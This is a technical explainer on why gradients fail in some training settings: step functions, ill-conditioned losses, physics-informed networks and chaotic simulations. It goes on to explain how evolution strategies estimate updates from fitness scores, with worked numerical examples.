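Transformers combine residual connections with normalization, and engineers usually add gradient clipping. Transformers also connect distant positions in a text directly, so the number of Jacobians multiplied together depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. With these repairs, vanishing gradients seldom prevent an ordinary deep network from training. The repairs don't help when the long product of Jacobians comes from an outside system that engineers can't redesign, such as a chaotic simulation.

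### Slopes of exactly zero

Some networks contain step functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Binary networks use them to round weights or signals to +1 or −1. Spiking networks imitate nerve cells, and each unit sends a pulse only when its internal voltage crosses a threshold. If every path from a weight to the output passes through a step function, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is zero almost everywhere.

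A ReLU unit can end up in the same state. Suppose its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its positive weights add up to 3, and a bad update moves its constant term to −10. The sum entering the unit is now at most −7, so the unit's output and slope are zero for every example. Its weights receive no gradient, and this "dead" unit can't recover unless the layers below change its inputs enough. A common fix, the leaky ReLU, gives negative inputs a small slope such as 0.01.

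Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested several ways to train through an activation function with 55 steps. The target was u(v·x), where v is a hidden list of weights and u rounds its input down to the nearest of a set of known levels. Backpropagation gives a gradient of zero here, so they tried four alternatives:

- Replacing each step with a steep sigmoid gave a gradient, but training was slow and sometimes failed completely. A bad starting value for the constant term put the network on a wide, almost flat stretch.
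- An ordinary four-layer network learned a reasonable approximation that was inaccurate near the jumps.
- A classifier that treated each level as a separate class also blurred the boundaries, and it needed more data because it ignored the order of the levels.
- Keeping u in the forward pass but replacing its slope with 1 in the backward pass gave the best accuracy and the shortest training time.

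The successful update subtracts a multiple of (u(w·x) − u(v·x))x from the current weights w, where u(w·x) is the output and u(v·x) is the right answer. For example, suppose u rounds down to a whole number, with x = 1, v = 3.2 and w = 1.7. The output is 1 and the right answer is 3, so the error is −2. The true gradient is zero, but with a learning rate of 0.1 this update moves w to 1.9. Further updates increase w until it reaches 3 and the output is right.

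This works because u never decreases. If w·x is larger than v·x, then u(w·x) is at least as large as u(v·x), so the error either has the correct sign or is zero. A small enough step, averaged over the data, can't move w further from v. Adam Kalai and others developed the method in 2009 and 2011 and proved that it converges if the slope of u is bounded. The slope is not bounded at a jump, so the proof doesn't cover the experiment.

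The straight-through estimator applies the same replacement inside deep networks. The forward pass uses the real step function, and the backward pass treats it as the identity, often only for inputs within some range around the step. Spiking networks usually replace the step's derivative with a smooth bump, called a surrogate gradient. These are the usual ways to train binary, low-precision and spiking networks, and they take about as much compute as ordinary backpropagation.

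However, the resulting numbers are not the gradient of the network's actual loss. The argument for one layer doesn't extend to a stack of layers, where the replacement gradient can point in a bad direction. The method also needs access to the step function, so it can't be used when the score comes from an outside program.

### Steep and shallow directions

When a loss is much steeper in one direction than in another, the steep direction limits the learning rate, so progress along the shallow one is slow. The condition number measures this imbalance as the largest curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) divided by the smallest. For the loss ½(10,000a² + b²), it is 10,000.

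At a learning rate of 0.0001, *a* reaches zero in one step, but *b* shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The best fixed learning rate only halves the number of steps. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, reduces it to a few hundred, because the number of steps then grows with the square root of the condition number.

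Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and reaches the minimum of this loss in one step. Adam, the most widely used optimizer, is a cheaper approximation that divides each weight's derivative by a running average of its recent size. This helps when the steep direction lines up with a single weight. If we turn the same valley by 45 degrees, both weights have a curvature of 5,000.5, and no separate rescaling of the two can improve the condition number. The optimizer would have to know how the weights interact. (CMA-ES learns such interactions from scores alone.)

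Bad conditioning can slow down even a problem with no false minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network the heights, at 100 points, of a curve made of straight pieces. The network had to output where the slope changed and by how much. The correct output at each point is the height before it, minus twice the height at it, plus the height after it. For the heights 2, 3, 2 this gives 2 − 6 + 2 = −2, which is the change in slope from +1 to −1.

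| Method | Condition number for n points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, n² weights | at least of order n^3.5 | very slow, with clear errors at the corners |
| Convolution, the same 3 weights at every point | of order n³ | faster and more accurate |
| Convolution with whitened inputs | about 1 | quickly became extremely accurate |

For 100 points, n^3.5 is 10 million and n³ is one million, ignoring constant factors. The scaling is bad because neighbouring heights are almost equal, so the inputs vary a lot in the direction (1, 1, 1) and very little in the direction (1, −2, 1), which contains the answer.

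Whitening multiplies each group of three heights by a matrix that evens out this variation. This took little computation because the convolution needed only a 3-by-3 matrix of correlations, while the dense layer would have needed a 100-by-100 one. A deeper network with several ReLU layers still missed the corners.

### Networks that have to satisfy an equation

Bad conditioning remains a serious obstacle in physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position, and sometimes a time, as input and returns a physical quantity such as pressure. Its loss includes a residual loss, which measures how badly the output violates a differential equation, and a boundary loss, which measures how far the output is from known values at the edges of the domain.

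Researchers call the resulting difficulties "gradient pathologies", a term from *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks* (2020; journal version 2021). Wang, Teng and Perdikaris trained a network with four layers of 50 units on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves. After 40,000 steps the error was still above 15 per cent, and the fit was especially poor at the boundary. The derivatives of the boundary loss were close to zero, while those of the residual loss were much larger.

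A simpler equation with the solution sin(Cx) suggests why. Differentiating the solution twice multiplies it by C², and squaring the residual turns this factor into C⁴. The upper bound on the residual gradient therefore grows as C⁴, while the bound on the boundary gradient does not grow with C. At C = 10, the bounds differ by a factor of about 10,000. The network therefore learns to satisfy the equation and neglects the boundary values, without which an equation can have infinitely many solutions.

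The residual loss also had curvatures of up to 100,000. Plain gradient descent is stable only for learning rates below 2 divided by the largest curvature, or 0.00002 in this case.

To balance the two losses, they multiplied the boundary loss by a factor that they adjusted during training. The factor is a running average of the largest residual derivative divided by the average size of the boundary derivatives. This reduced the Helmholtz error to 1.3 per cent, and a modified network reduced it to 0.4 per cent.

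Rescaling can't help if the residual and boundary gradients point in opposite directions. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this conflict to the many solutions that an equation has without its boundary values. For example, every straight line satisfies u″ = 0, and the boundary values determine which line is the solution. In the loss landscape, these solutions form a long valley. The residual gradient keeps the weights at the bottom, while the boundary gradient points along the valley and partly up its side. The condition number at the paper's trained solutions was above 10²². The paper rewrites the terms that fix the solution's value and delays the residual loss, so that training doesn't drop into a bad part of the valley too early.

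Wang, Bhartari and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Alignment in Physics-informed Neural Networks*, measured the conflict with an alignment score. For two gradients, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Under Adam and similar optimizers, the score fluctuated around or below zero early in training. It was higher under optimizers that approximate the curvature, and highest under SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates estimated separately for each weight matrix. The rotation lets SOAP handle the tilted valley where Adam fails.

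SOAP reduced the error from 20.4 to 3.2 per cent for a turbulent flow and from 32.4 to 4.0 per cent for the flow in a box with a moving lid, but training took about twice as long. SOAP is practical because it never stores the full curvature matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so that matrix would have a trillion entries, while SOAP stores a few million numbers.

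Other methods change the direction of the gradient so that a small step doesn't increase any of the losses. But *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) found that the optimizer can undo this correction. Suppose two losses have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the corrected direction is (1, −0.5). Its dot products with the gradients are 1 and 0.5, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. If the optimizer then rescales the coordinates by 0.1 and 10, the direction becomes (0.1, −5). Its dot product with (1, 1) is −4.9, so the step now increases the second loss.

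In the experiments, this happened in up to 86.3 per cent of steps, and it also happened with optimizers that use curvature. A higher average alignment therefore doesn't guarantee that every loss falls at every step. Correcting the final update instead of the gradient removed the conflict and reduced the error by up to 98.2 per cent in individual cases.

Optimizers can use much more of the curvature when the network is small. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (*Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, 2025) used a Gauss-Newton method, which estimates the curvature from first derivatives. For two solutions of a simplified fluid equation, the residual was around 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. They had built known properties of the solutions into the networks and did not present the method as a general equation solver.

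The main limit on this approach is the size of the network. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* reports that earlier methods of this kind could handle only a few thousand weights, and proposes an approximation that needs less computation for larger networks. Low numerical precision is another limit. By a rule of thumb that Engelken cites, solving a linear system with a condition number of 10ᵖ loses at least p digits, and 32-bit numbers have only about seven. In one test by Wang, Bhartari and colleagues, a natural-gradient method, which also rescales the gradient with a full matrix, had an error of about 5 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic and less than one part in a million in 64-bit.

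*Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) extends convergence proofs to second-order training, for linear equations and very wide networks. But better optimizers don't make every network trainable. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct a rapidly oscillating sound field in liquid metal. Five standard types of network generally failed, even with 64-bit arithmetic, an optimizer that estimates curvature, and 136 values of the true solution to learn from. A shallow network built from polynomials reached an error of around 1 per cent. For the higher vibrations of a beam, accurate solutions required the shallow network, the better optimizer and 64-bit arithmetic together.

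## Why can a correct gradient through a long simulation be useless?

A robot simulation is a long chain of small time steps, and its gradient contains the same kind of Jacobian product as a recurrent network's. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) showed that the gradient of such a simulation can be exactly right and still too noisy to train with, because many simulated systems are chaotic.

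### Where chaos enters the gradient

Write sₜ for the state of the simulation at step t (for a robot, the positions and velocities of its parts) and θ for the weights in training. Each step computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, θ)

and the total loss adds up a loss lₜ from every step. The weights influence lₜ through all the earlier states, so the chain rule gives

dlₜ/dθ = ∂lₜ/∂θ + Σₖ ∂lₜ/∂sₜ · (Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁) · ∂sₖ/∂θ

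where k runs over the steps up to t and each J is the Jacobian of one step. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the long-run growth rate of this product:

λ = limit of (1/T) · log ‖J_T ⋯ J₁‖ as T grows

The double bars stand for the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector. If λ is positive, the distance between two simulations that start almost identically grows by a factor of about e^λ per step. A system is chaotic if this happens while its states stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating cycle.

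The rule sₜ₊₁ = 4sₜ(1 − sₜ) is a simple example. Its Lyapunov exponent is log 2, so small differences double at each step on average. After 30 steps, the derivative of the state with respect to the starting value is typically around a billion. But s stays between 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising at that slope for more than a billionth of a unit. Moving the starting value by a few billionths can therefore flip the sign of the derivative. The derivative is correct at each point, but it is useless to an optimizer because it holds only over an interval much smaller than the optimizer's steps.

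A gradient can also be wrong, which is a separate problem. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that is 1 if θ plus random noise is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome rises smoothly with θ, but the derivative of almost every run is zero, so averaging more runs still gives zero instead of the slope. Collisions and friction can produce such jumps. In a smooth chaotic system, the derivatives of individual runs average to the correct gradient, but their variance grows roughly as e^(2λT). With λ = 0.1 and T = 100 steps, the variance, and therefore the number of runs needed, grows by a factor of about 485 million.

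### Measuring the slope of a rippled bowl

Metz and colleagues illustrate the variance with a function of one variable:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

This loss is a wide bowl covered in ripples, and w sets the ripples' frequency. We add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x and want the slope of the average loss. When w is large, the ripples cancel in the average, leaving the slope of the bowl, x/50, which is 0.1 at x = 5.

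The pathwise gradient averages the loss's derivative, 0.1(w/π)cos(xw/π) + x/50, over the noisy values of x. Since the square of a cosine averages one half, the derivative's variance for large w is about 0.01(w/π)²/2, or 0.0005w².

The slope can also be estimated from loss values alone, as evolution strategies do. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian, subtract the average loss from l(x + 0.3ε), multiply by ε/0.3, and average over many draws. A ripple changes a loss value by at most 0.1, however rapid it is, so the variance stays bounded. At x = 5 the two variances per sample are:

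| w | Pathwise gradient | Estimate from loss values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 507 | 0.076 |

When w = 1, the pathwise gradient measures the slope to within 0.01 from one derivative, while the method that uses loss values needs about 200 of them. When w = 1,000, the pathwise gradient needs about 5 million samples and the loss-value method needs about 760.

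In a chaotic simulation, the frequency of the ripples grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suh and colleagues proved a bound on the variance of the gradient estimate computed from loss values, for simulations with bounded total loss. The bound is proportional to the number of steps times the number of noisy dimensions, and doesn't depend on the size of the simulator's derivatives. This is a great advantage in long chaotic simulations, but because the bound grows with the number of noisy dimensions, the method takes a lot of compute in large problems.

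### A robot, an optimizer and a box of disks

Metz and colleagues looked for this pattern in three applications. The first was Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator with a neural network as its policy. They fixed all the random numbers and moved the network's weights along a random line. The loss was smooth over a few simulated steps but became jagged over more. Averaging the loss over runs with different random numbers made it smooth again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

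To check the cause, Metz and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, the factors by which a matrix scales its characteristic directions. With ordinary starting weights, many eigenvalues had magnitudes above 1 and the gradient exploded. When they multiplied the same weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. This simulator is therefore not always chaotic, but they point out that optimization tends to move towards the unstable regions.

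The second application was a learned optimizer, a small network that replaces the update rule of gradient descent. It trained another small network, with two layers of 32 units, to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each time step is one update, and the state is the digit network's weights. The loss was again smooth for short training runs and partly jagged for long ones, even though every run used the same batch of data. The variance exploded at some settings of the optimizer and grew only modestly at others. Metz and colleagues chose the plotted direction from ten candidates to show the instability, and many other directions were flat and well behaved. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

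The third was a model of a material in which disks of two sizes repel each other in a box. An optimizer moved the disks from random positions towards a low-energy packing, and the experimenters differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. A tiny change in the starting positions could lead to a quite different packing. Over up to 256 steps, the average energy changed smoothly with the diameter, but the variance of its gradient grew quickly, especially for the smallest disks. In earlier work, the same kind of derivative was usable because the disks started close to a stable packing.

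### Networks that have to be chaotic

*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that exploding gradients are unavoidable when a recurrent network has to imitate a chaotic system, such as the weather. The network's loss gradients stay bounded if it settles into a stable state or cycle, but if it settles into chaotic motion, they diverge as the sequence gets longer, for almost every starting state. They diverge because the gradient contains the same product of Jacobians that defines the Lyapunov exponent, and chaos requires that exponent to be positive.

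The theorem covers LSTMs too. Architectures that force the product of Jacobians to stay small avoid the explosion only by making chaos impossible. A linear recurrent model is one example. Its Jacobian is the same at every step, so limiting the eigenvalues of one matrix is enough to control the gradient (*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, 2026). Changing the numerical method doesn't help either. In *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026), a network was trained on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, and its gradients exploded because of the dynamics, not the equation solver.

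To remedy this, Mikhaeil and colleagues use the observed data during training to compute a new internal state for the network every τ time steps. Replacing the old state with this one puts the network back on the true path and cuts the chain of Jacobians. They recommend τ = ln 2/λ, the time in which a small error doubles. On the Lorenz system, an LSTM reproduced the motion well with τ = 30 but poorly with τ = 5 or τ = 200. Gradient clipping did much worse, as did cutting the sequence into windows of the same length without correcting the state. The method needs a record of the path to follow, which is usually missing when a robot has to discover a movement for itself.

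### Shorter chains

Truncated backpropagation stops the error signal after a fixed number of steps, which limits the number of Jacobians in the product. This biases the gradient, because it no longer includes later consequences. Suppose that increasing an action raises the reward at the next step at a rate of 1 and lowers the reward 50 steps later at a rate of 3. The true derivative of the total reward is −2, but a chain cut after 20 steps gives +1, and more data won't correct the error.

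In the Ant experiment, Metz and colleagues found no useful policy by differentiating through all 400 steps, despite an extensive search over training settings. When they differentiated through very short stretches of the simulation, the robot typically learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet. Only a narrow range of lengths in between produced a walking gait. Clipping the gradients didn't work at any setting they tried. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient method that uses rewards but not the simulator's derivatives, easily beat all of these attempts.

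*PIPPS* (Parmas et al., 2018) had already explained why clipping can fail here. In a chaotic system, even the direction of the gradient is close to random, so training becomes a random walk. In a task where a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, moving the policy's weights along a line increased the variance of the pathwise gradient by a factor of about 400,000. An accurate pathwise gradient at that point would have needed around 400 million simulated runs, while estimates based on outcome values needed a few hundred.

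SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), introduced in 2022, improves on plain truncation by adding a critic, a second network that predicts the reward after the chain ends. The critic restores some of the long-term information that truncation removes, but its errors also affect the gradient. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reports that SHAC trained a robot control policy in a detailed simulator where carefully tuned PPO failed.

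### Mixing two estimates

The pathwise gradient is better in smooth regions and the estimate from outcomes is better in chaotic ones, so another option is to average them. If the two estimates are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances. For example, variances of 1 and 9 give weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a combined variance of 0.9. Parmas and colleagues averaged the estimates this way at every step of the backward pass, so their method could use derivatives over short stretches even when derivatives over the whole run were useless. In 100 repetitions of a unicycle-balancing task, it succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for pathwise gradients and 47 per cent for the estimate from outcomes.

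The weights are reliable only if the measured variances are accurate. Suh and colleagues describe a quantity that is usually 0 but takes the value 10,000 once in 10,000 samples. Its average is 1, but 99 per cent of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros. The measured variance is then also zero, so the mixture gives a high weight to the wrong estimate. A very stiff collision can make a pathwise gradient behave this way. To address this, they limit the weight of the pathwise gradient when it differs too much from the other estimate.

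Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed this failure on tasks built around collisions and friction. But they had to tune the permitted disagreement separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. On the standard Ant and Hopper robots, even with much stiffer contacts than usual, weighting by variance at every time step gave the best results without any check for jumps. This suggests that variance is a bigger obstacle than bias on common robot benchmarks.

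### Where exact gradients now work

Several groups have made gradients usable by changing the simulated contacts. *DiffContact* (2026) describes two methods for walking robots, one that smooths the contacts and one that differentiates a simpler model of the body. Both produced policies that worked on real robots. But softening the contacts too much is risky. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance. Policies trained with the softest contacts fell in every trial when transferred to another simulator, while those trained with the stiffest never fell.

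To keep the contacts stiff, they simulated ten slightly different versions of each hard impact and averaged them, which also averaged the derivatives. With chains of 32 steps and a critic, the method reached rewards comparable to PPO's with less than a tenth of the samples, and its policies worked on a real robot. Plain SHAC stalled at a low reward.

Lu and Chen (2026), in *∇Mimic*, went further and used the exact derivatives of a full contact simulation almost everywhere. They first examined why SHAC failed on the same humanoid model. In the update that stopped one training run, one gradient out of 131,072 was about 2 billion times the median, which had barely changed. Clipping the combined gradient would have shrunk the useful gradients to almost nothing. Lu and Chen instead limited each sample's gradient to three times the median during backpropagation, and then limited how far each update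 could move the target actions. Without the per-sample clipping, every run of the final version collapsed.

One policy learned to imitate 40 recorded human motions, using a critic and chains of 64 steps, or 1.28 seconds of movement. It took 1.5 minutes to pass the score that PPO reached in six hours, and it eventually scored 0.929, while PPO stayed below 0.82 in runs of 13 to 17 hours. Chains of 16 steps failed because the critic's predictions diverged, and chains of 128 steps were stable but slower.

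This task suits gradients unusually well because the robot receives a reward at every step for staying close to the recorded motion. Lu and Chen caution that differentiating the simulator may not help when the reward comes seconds later. At their control rate, ten seconds is 500 steps. Over only 32 steps, the largest values in SHAC's unclipped gradients grew by eight to nine orders of magnitude relative to the median.

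## How does an evolution strategy turn scores into an update?

On the rippled bowl, random changes to x and the resulting losses were enough to estimate a slope. An evolution strategy does the same with all of a network's weights at once. It estimates the slope of a blurred version of the fitness, which has a gradient even where the fitness itself has none.

### The smoothed objective and its gradient

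Write θ for the list of current weights and F(θ) for the fitness of the network. To perturb the network, draw ε, a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and use the weights θ + σε. The smoothed objective is the average fitness of all such networks:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

where E stands for the average over ε. Its gradient takes four steps to derive.

1. Let z = θ + σε be the perturbed weights and p(z) their probability density, a Gaussian centred on θ. Then J(θ) = ∫ F(z) p(z) dz.
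2. Differentiate with respect to θ. For a fixed z, only p(z) depends on θ, so ∇J = ∫ F(z) ∇p(z) dz.
3. Since ∇p = p∇log p, as in the policy gradient, ∇J = E[F(z) ∇log p(z)].
4. For this Gaussian, log p(z) is a constant minus ‖z − θ‖²/(2σ²), so ∇log p(z) = (z − θ)/σ² = ε/σ.

The result is

∇J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

which is the average of noise times fitness, divided by σ. It contains no derivative of F because moving θ doesn't change the fitness at any fixed point z. It only changes how often the search lands there. The fitness can therefore jump, or come from a program that nobody can differentiate. Unlike REINFORCE, the method doesn't need backpropagation for ∇log p either, because the noise is in the weights and ∇log p is just ε/σ.

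The density does have to be smooth. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a counterexample in which x is uniform between 0 and θ. The average of x is θ/2, so its slope with respect to θ is ½, but the formula in step 3 gives −½ because it leaves out the movement of the upper edge. A Gaussian has no edge, so it avoids this problem. The survey traces this type of estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing stable nuclear reactors.

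### Smoothing a step

Suppose the fitness F is 1 if a weight is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the weight is 1 unit below the threshold. The slope of F there is zero, but J is the chance that a perturbed weight lands above the threshold, and its slope is exp(−1/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

| σ | Chance of clearing the threshold | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
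| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

With σ = 1, about one candidate in six scores a point, and the estimate soon points towards the threshold. Suh and colleagues proved that such an estimate is right on average even when the fitness jumps. With σ = 0.1, the slope is about 10⁻²¹, and the search would need around 10²³ candidates for one success. Until then, every score and every update is zero. Smoothing therefore helps on flat ground only if the noise reaches points with a different score. But too much noise weakens the slope, which is greatest when σ equals the distance to the step.

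### An average over a neighbourhood

An evolution strategy looks for weights whose neighbours score well on average, and these need not be the weights that score best. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, demonstrated the difference on landscapes with two weights, including a hill with a hole of zero fitness at its peak. With σ = 0.16, the search settled with its centre in the hole because so many of its candidates landed on the high ground around it, even though the central weights themselves scored zero. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences did.

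The same averaging helped on a slope interrupted by a flat strip of zero fitness. With σ = 0.18, some candidates landed beyond the strip and the search crossed it, while finite differences and a narrower search got stuck. Finite differences with strong momentum crossed too, but they also ran off the edge in a control landscape with nothing on the far side. The wide search stopped there, because none of its candidates had found anything worth moving towards. (Whether large networks trained this way also tolerate changes to their weights is a separate question.)

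The size of the neighbourhood depends on the number of weights, d, as well as on σ. A typical perturbation has length σ√d, which is 20 for a million weights and σ = 0.02. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, ∇J approaches the ordinary gradient of F, provided F is smooth near the current weights. With a larger σ, the two can differ a lot.

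### One update by hand

Nobody can average over every possible ε, so the algorithm uses N random draws. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give this basic form:

```
input: weights θ, perturbation scale σ, learning rate α, population size N
repeat:
    for i = 1 to N:
        draw εᵢ, a list of d standard Gaussian numbers
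        Fᵢ = fitness of the network with weights θ + σεᵢ
    g = (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + ... + F_Nε_N) / (Nσ)
    θ = θ + αg
```

Take the toy network from the first section, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and a loss of 0.166. Let the fitness be minus the loss. Backpropagation gives (0.906, 0.266) as the gradient of the fitness, and for σ = 0.1 the gradient of J is nearly the same. Four perturbations give these scores:

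| ε | Weights tried | Fitness | Fitness minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.6, 2.05) | −0.080 | 0.121 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.45, 2.1) | −0.189 | 0.012 |
| (−1.5, −1) | (0.35, 1.9) | −0.371 | −0.170 |
| (0.5, −1.5) | (0.55, 1.85) | −0.165 | 0.036 |

The strategy multiplies each ε by its fitness, adds up the results and divides by Nσ = 0.4, which gives the estimate g = (1.22, 0.97). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.622 and 2.097, and the loss falls to 0.058. This is lower than the 0.090 that one step of backpropagation reached, but only because this step is longer, since its direction is 22 degrees off from backpropagation's.

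### Baselines and mirrored pairs

If the fitness is instead defined as 10 minus the loss, the best weights stay the same, but the four perturbations now give g = (−11.3, −24.0), which points the wrong way. The four ε's happen to add up to (−0.5, −1) instead of zero, and the formula multiplies that sum by 10. This effect averages out over many draws, but in a small population it can outweigh the effect of the loss.

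The remedy is to subtract a constant, the baseline, from every score. Since ε averages zero, this doesn't change the average of the estimate. Subtracting the mean score in the example gives (0.97, 0.47) for either definition of the fitness, and the direction is now less than 10 degrees off. (A mean that includes the candidate's own score also shrinks the estimate by a factor of (N − 1)/N on average, which a larger learning rate makes up for.)

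Another common baseline is the score of the unperturbed network. With this baseline, the method amounts to finite differences along random directions, as Salimans and colleagues point out. *Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation*, by Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues, derives the baseline that minimises the variance for policy gradients with parameter-based exploration, a closely related method.

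A baseline can still mislead when the scores are lopsided. If a few candidates fail disastrously, they drag the mean down, and mediocre candidates then count as good ones. Sehnke (2013), in *Efficient Baseline-free Sampling in Parameter Exploring Policy Gradients*, describes mirrored pairs as a way around this. For each ε, the algorithm tries both θ + σε and θ − σε, and uses the difference between their scores. With m pairs, the estimate is

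g = (1/(2mσ)) · Σ [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] · εᵢ

Any constant in the fitness cancels. So does its curvature, which changes both scores by the same amount, as *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) notes. (Some programs divide by mσ instead of 2mσ, which doubles the estimate, so learning rates don't always carry over from one program to another.)

In the toy example, mirroring the first two perturbations also takes four runs of the network. The score differences are 0.208 and −0.038, and the estimate is (0.57, 0.17), which is too short but points in almost exactly the right direction. Random pairs would usually do worse, because these two perturbations are at right angles and there are only two weights to cover.

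Because only differences between scores matter, the weights can improve even when every candidate is worse than the current network. Suppose F(w) = 0.1w − w² and w is currently 0. Candidates at +1 and −1 score −0.9 and −1.1, both below the current score of 0. Half the difference between their scores is 0.1, which is the slope of F at 0. Increasing w by half that amount, to 0.05, reaches the maximum of F.

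In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) report several training runs in which almost every candidate did worse than the current network for nearly the whole run, yet the network kept improving. The networks included an image classifier with 60,000 weights and language models with 7 billion. Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that perturbations occasionally lead to a better return.

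The researchers also tried moving only in the direction of the best of 30 candidates, with the step scaled down to the usual size. This worked too, but the weighted sum of all 30 did clearly better, so the weaker candidates contribute useful information.

### Ranks and z-scores

One extreme score can dominate the sum even after the program subtracts a baseline. Most programs therefore rescale the scores before using them, a step known as fitness shaping. *EA4LLM* (2025), which applies evolutionary methods to language models, offers two ways to do this. The first converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the population mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The second, linear ranking, sorts the candidates by score and spaces their weights in the sum evenly from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best.

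Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, use a third option, a logarithmic ranking that favours the top candidates and treats the bottom half alike. For four candidates with one extreme score, the three compare as follows:

| Score | z-score | Linear rank | Logarithmic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
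| 1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.25 |

The z-score almost erases the differences among the lower three, while linear ranking keeps them. Replacing the fitness with its logarithm, or any other function that preserves the order, also leaves the ranked update unchanged. Wierstra and colleagues found that the exact formula mattered little as long as it used ranks. Salimans and colleagues report that ranking made the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training. The shaped update no longer estimates ∇J exactly, but according to *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, it keeps the right direction when σ is small.

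Recent work on language models has mostly moved from ranks to z-scores, which can fail in very small populations. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) examines training with two mirrored pairs. If the pairs' score differences are 0.001 and 0.002, z-scoring turns them into −1 and 1, as it does with 0.1 and 0.9. Negligible differences therefore cause as large an update as big ones, whereas unscaled updates shrink with the differences.

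Cho and Han tested this on three language models and two tasks, scoring each answer as right or wrong. With z-scoring, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations. Without it, accuracy improved in five and did not collapse in the sixth, where the smallest model was too weak to learn from the mathematics problems.

### Sending one number per candidate

The candidates don't depend on each other, so each can run on a different machine. But the update uses every εᵢ, and each εᵢ has one number per weight. With a million weights and four bytes per number, that is 4 megabytes per candidate per step.

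Salimans and colleagues avoided sending the perturbations between machines by sharing random seeds. A computer produces its random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If every machine has the others' seeds, each can recreate all the perturbations. The machines then only have to exchange the fitness scores, a few bytes per candidate, and each computes the same update.

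The drawback is that every machine has to recreate all N perturbations. To speed this up, Salimans and colleagues generated one large block of noise at the start and had each machine read from a random position in it. Even with 1,440 parallel workers, each on one processor core, recreating the perturbations and computing the update took only a small fraction of the total time. Sarkar and colleagues regenerate the noise whenever they need it, so it doesn't have to stay in memory.

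### Natural evolution strategies

So far σ has been fixed. A search that could adjust it would start wide, to find the right region, and then narrow down. The obvious approach is to treat σ as one more number to improve and follow the gradient of J with respect to both the centre μ and σ. For a single weight, a candidate μ + σε with fitness F contributes

change in μ ∝ F · ε/σ

change in σ ∝ F · (ε² − 1)/σ

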